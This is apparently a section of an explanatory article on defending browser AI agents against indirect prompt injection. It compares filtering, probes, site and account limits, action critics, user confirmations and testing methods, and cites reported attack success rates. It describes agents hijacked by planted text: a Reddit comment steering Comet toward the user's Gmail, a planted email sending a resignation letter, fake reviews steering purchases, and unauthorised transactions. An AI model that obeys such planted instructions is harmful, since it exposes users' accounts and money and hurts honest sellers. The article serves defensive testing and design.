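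The agent's software can instead remove hidden text before the model reads the page. In the tests by Roesner and Kohlbrenner, five of the eight configurations did not read hidden elements. Filtering out hidden text could remove most known planted instructions, because few are visible to human visitors. But the agent might also miss useful text, such as a coffee grinder's specifications in a tab that opens only after a click. Filtering also does not protect the agent from a hostile review in visible text.

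Trail of Bits also suggests showing the user the exact text the model will receive. This would reveal hidden text, but Trail of Bits expects few people to read long documents carefully. It thinks previews are more useful for short texts, or when the software highlights suspicious passages.

### Screening what the agent reads

While Chrome's agent plans its next step, a classifier checks each page for planted instructions and can stop the agent from taking actions based on a suspicious page. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes similar probes that scan the text reaching the model. If a probe detects a likely attack, the software warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion and to check with the user if necessary.

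Anthropic's results show how much the benefit of probes can vary.

| Model and test | Attacks that succeeded without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, graphical interface | 0.07% | 0.07% |

Probes reduced successful attacks by more than three quarters in the coding tests but by only about 5% in the browser test. The browser test used Anthropic's probes from November 2025, which the company has since extended to more types of attack. Still, a filter's success in coding tests is weak evidence that it will work on web pages.

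The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless page in 1,000. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every 8 genuine ones at the archive's rate of 8 affected pages per million. If each alarm interrupted the user, people would soon stop paying attention. Warning the model is less disruptive than stopping the task, but it gives weaker protection because the model can ignore the warning. Neither Parker's account nor Anthropic's announcement includes a false-alarm rate for ordinary pages.

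### Limiting sites and accounts

Limiting which sites an agent can open keeps it from misusing accounts on other sites. In Chrome's design, each task has one set of sites that the agent may read and another where it may also click and type. A separate component assigns sites to each set. It doesn't receive the text of web pages, so a planted instruction can't influence it directly.

Such a limit could have stopped Brave's attack on Comet even after the model had followed the instructions in the planted comment, because summarising a Reddit post does not require access to the user's Gmail or Perplexity account.

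Roesner and Kohlbrenner show that in the least restrictive browsers, an attacker who succeeds with a prompt injection can use the agent to steal content from other sites or act on them as the user. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers serving serious security flaws* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that four of the seven browsers were vulnerable. But the researchers demonstrated a full attack only on ChatGPT Atlas, and found that several others met the conditions for one.

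Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule. An agent that has not read any site may send requests anywhere. Once it has read one site, it may send requests only to that site. If it has read several, it must not send any requests, because nobody can tell which site influenced the model. Trail of Bits would treat a web search as reading several sites.

Applied literally, this rule would prevent an agent from comparing coffee grinders at two shops in the same session or opening the results of its own search. Trail of Bits acknowledges that the idea needs more research. Chrome's design allows the comparison because both shops are relevant to the task, but it depends on the separate component to identify relevant sites correctly.

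Limiting which accounts the agent can access is simpler. Trail of Bits recommends running the agent in a separate browser where the user is not logged in, and OpenAI advises people to use Atlas's logged-out mode whenever a task doesn't need an account. An agent can compare prices this way, but it can't read the user's email or use a saved shopping account. The user can log in for a particular task, which takes time but exposes only the accounts that the task needs.

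Trail of Bits also suggests giving the agent a separate tool for each service, such as one for Gmail, instead of a tool that can reach many services. This may require dozens of tools and would make unfamiliar services harder to use. Companies can restrict Claude in Chrome to approved domains, which keeps the agent away from most fake shops but also from new suppliers. The agent can still encounter hostile reviews on approved sites.

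None of these accounts gives a measured reduction in attacks. The case for the limits is that they still work when the model fails to recognise an attack.

### Checking actions before they run

Chrome uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, to compare each proposed action with the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but not the page text. Google Cloud tells business customers that the critic instantly vetoes a hijacked agent's actions. Parker more cautiously notes that the critic has less context than the main model. Neither account gives a success rate.

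Anthropic tested a similar check combined with its probes for the September 2026 system card of Claude Fable 5.1, making ten attack attempts in each of 110 browser environments. The attack success rate was 2.64% without these safeguards and zero with them. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, the safeguards reduced the rate from 6.04% to 0.09%.

This result is much better than the one probes alone achieved with Opus 4.5. The check on actions may explain much of the improvement, but the models and probes had also changed, and Anthropic didn't report a browser result for the check alone.

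Checks of this kind work best when the attacker wants something unrelated to the user's task. If a false review persuades an agent to buy a particular grinder for a user who asked for a grinder, the purchase matches the request and may pass the check. The most successful attacks in Wang and colleagues' mock shop worked this way. Catching them requires independently checking the claim itself, as the defence by Seip and colleagues does.

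### Asking the user

Chrome asks the user for permission before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The check for sensitive sites uses a fixed list, so it does not depend on the model's judgement. The agent also tries to pause before it buys something, makes a payment or sends a message.

Asking the user for confirmation can stop serious harm late in an attack. In one of OpenAI's tests, a planted email caused an agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of the out-of-office reply the user had requested. A confirmation request that displayed the letter would have given the user a chance to stop the agent from sending it.

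In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI measured the effect of a confirmation policy, a set of instructions for when the model should ask for approval. The table shows how often agents caused harmful outcomes in simulated workplaces.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | With policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
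| Data disclosure | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped the older model much more, probably because Astra already avoided most of the mistakes. It reduced unauthorised transactions for both models but did not reduce data disclosure for Astra. These tests used ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, not planted text, so they are indirect evidence about attacks. A model that follows a planted instruction might also ignore the policy, because the policy is also just an instruction.

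Frequent approval requests slow the agent down and lead people to approve without reading. Willison (2025), writing about the pilot version of Claude's browser extension, doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about these risks. Anthropic has since made automatic approval the default for actions that its classifier labels safe. This reduces interruptions, but most actions now happen without a person reviewing them first.

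A confirmation is more useful if it names the seller, the price or the recipient. A person might notice that a shop's address looks wrong, but is much less likely to notice that a planted review has taken a sale from an honest competitor.

### Designing a fair test

Testers have to run the same attacks with a defence on and off to learn what it contributes. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google does this for products such as Gmail and Docs. Google also keeps a filter's training examples separate from its test examples, so the filter can't score well just by memorising attacks. Gavish doesn't report any success rates.

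The test should cover the types of page and tool that the agent uses. For a shopping agent, these include framed ads, sponsored listings, reviews and tool results. Testers should use isolated copies so that no one else's agent reads the planted text. Google's automated tests of Chrome use isolated sites and prioritize attacks that could cause lasting harm.

Testers also need to record whether the hostile text reached the model. Anthropic found that agents sometimes take a path that avoids the text. Counting those runs as resisted attacks would make the model look safer than it is.

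The test should also include harmless pages, such as news stories about prompt injection and genuine reviews of AI products. Testers should report how often the defence causes a false alarm, an unnecessary question to the user or an unfinished task. To be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below one in 1,000, they would need to test about 3,000 harmless pages without a false alarm.

Attackers change their methods when a defence blocks them, so testing against a fixed list of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on 40 coding scenarios with an automated attacker that had 200 attempts at each. With probes on, the attacker succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios. A stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 36. Anthropic calls this a very permissive test, because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios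 and real attackers would risk detection after repeated attempts.

Web agents need similar tests. *MUZZLE*, by Syros, Rose and colleagues, describes an automated system that adapts to the agent's behaviour. The system found 44 new attacks on four web applications. OpenAI has also trained a model to find attacks on Atlas. The model can see the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't, so OpenAI hopes to find weaknesses before attackers do. OpenAI's post does not compare attack success rates before and after the resulting security update.

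By this standard, the absence of successful attacks in Anthropic's browser test is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Anthropic tested newer models with attacks from earlier tests against Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who studied the current product might do better. Even for attacks of the same kind, zero successes in 110 scenarios would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.7%.

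Testers should also measure how much harm successful attacks do, because a defence that lets through ten harmless changes of wording may be better than one that lets through a single payment. Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. Testers should record what the agent spent, sent, deleted or recommended, and include losses to sellers and other people as well as to the user.

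### Testing again after a change

A more capable model can be easier to attack. Without safeguards, 0.28% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in the browser test, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 5 and 2.64% against Fable 5.1. A company could therefore make its agent more vulnerable just by switching models.

An agent may also switch models during a task. When Anthropic's filters for cybersecurity or biology block a request to Fable 5.1, an older model can answer instead. This happened in about 16% of attempts in the browser test, but those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks, so testing Fable 5.1 alone would have missed most of them. Attacks succeeded in about 12% of attempts that involved an older model and 0.9% of the others.

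The tests also go out of date. After Opus 5 resisted every attack in Anthropic's original browser test, the company replaced that test with a harder one. In the new test, 3.8% of the attacks that reached Opus 5 succeeded. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models pass them too easily.

Fixes also need testing. Gavish explains that Google can quickly change simple rules to block a new attack, while retraining a filter or model takes longer. A quick rule may stop only the exact attack that prompted it, so testers should also try variations. Google generates variations of each attack it catalogues and uses them to retrain and test its filters. Outsiders should also test the fix, as Brave did with Comet.
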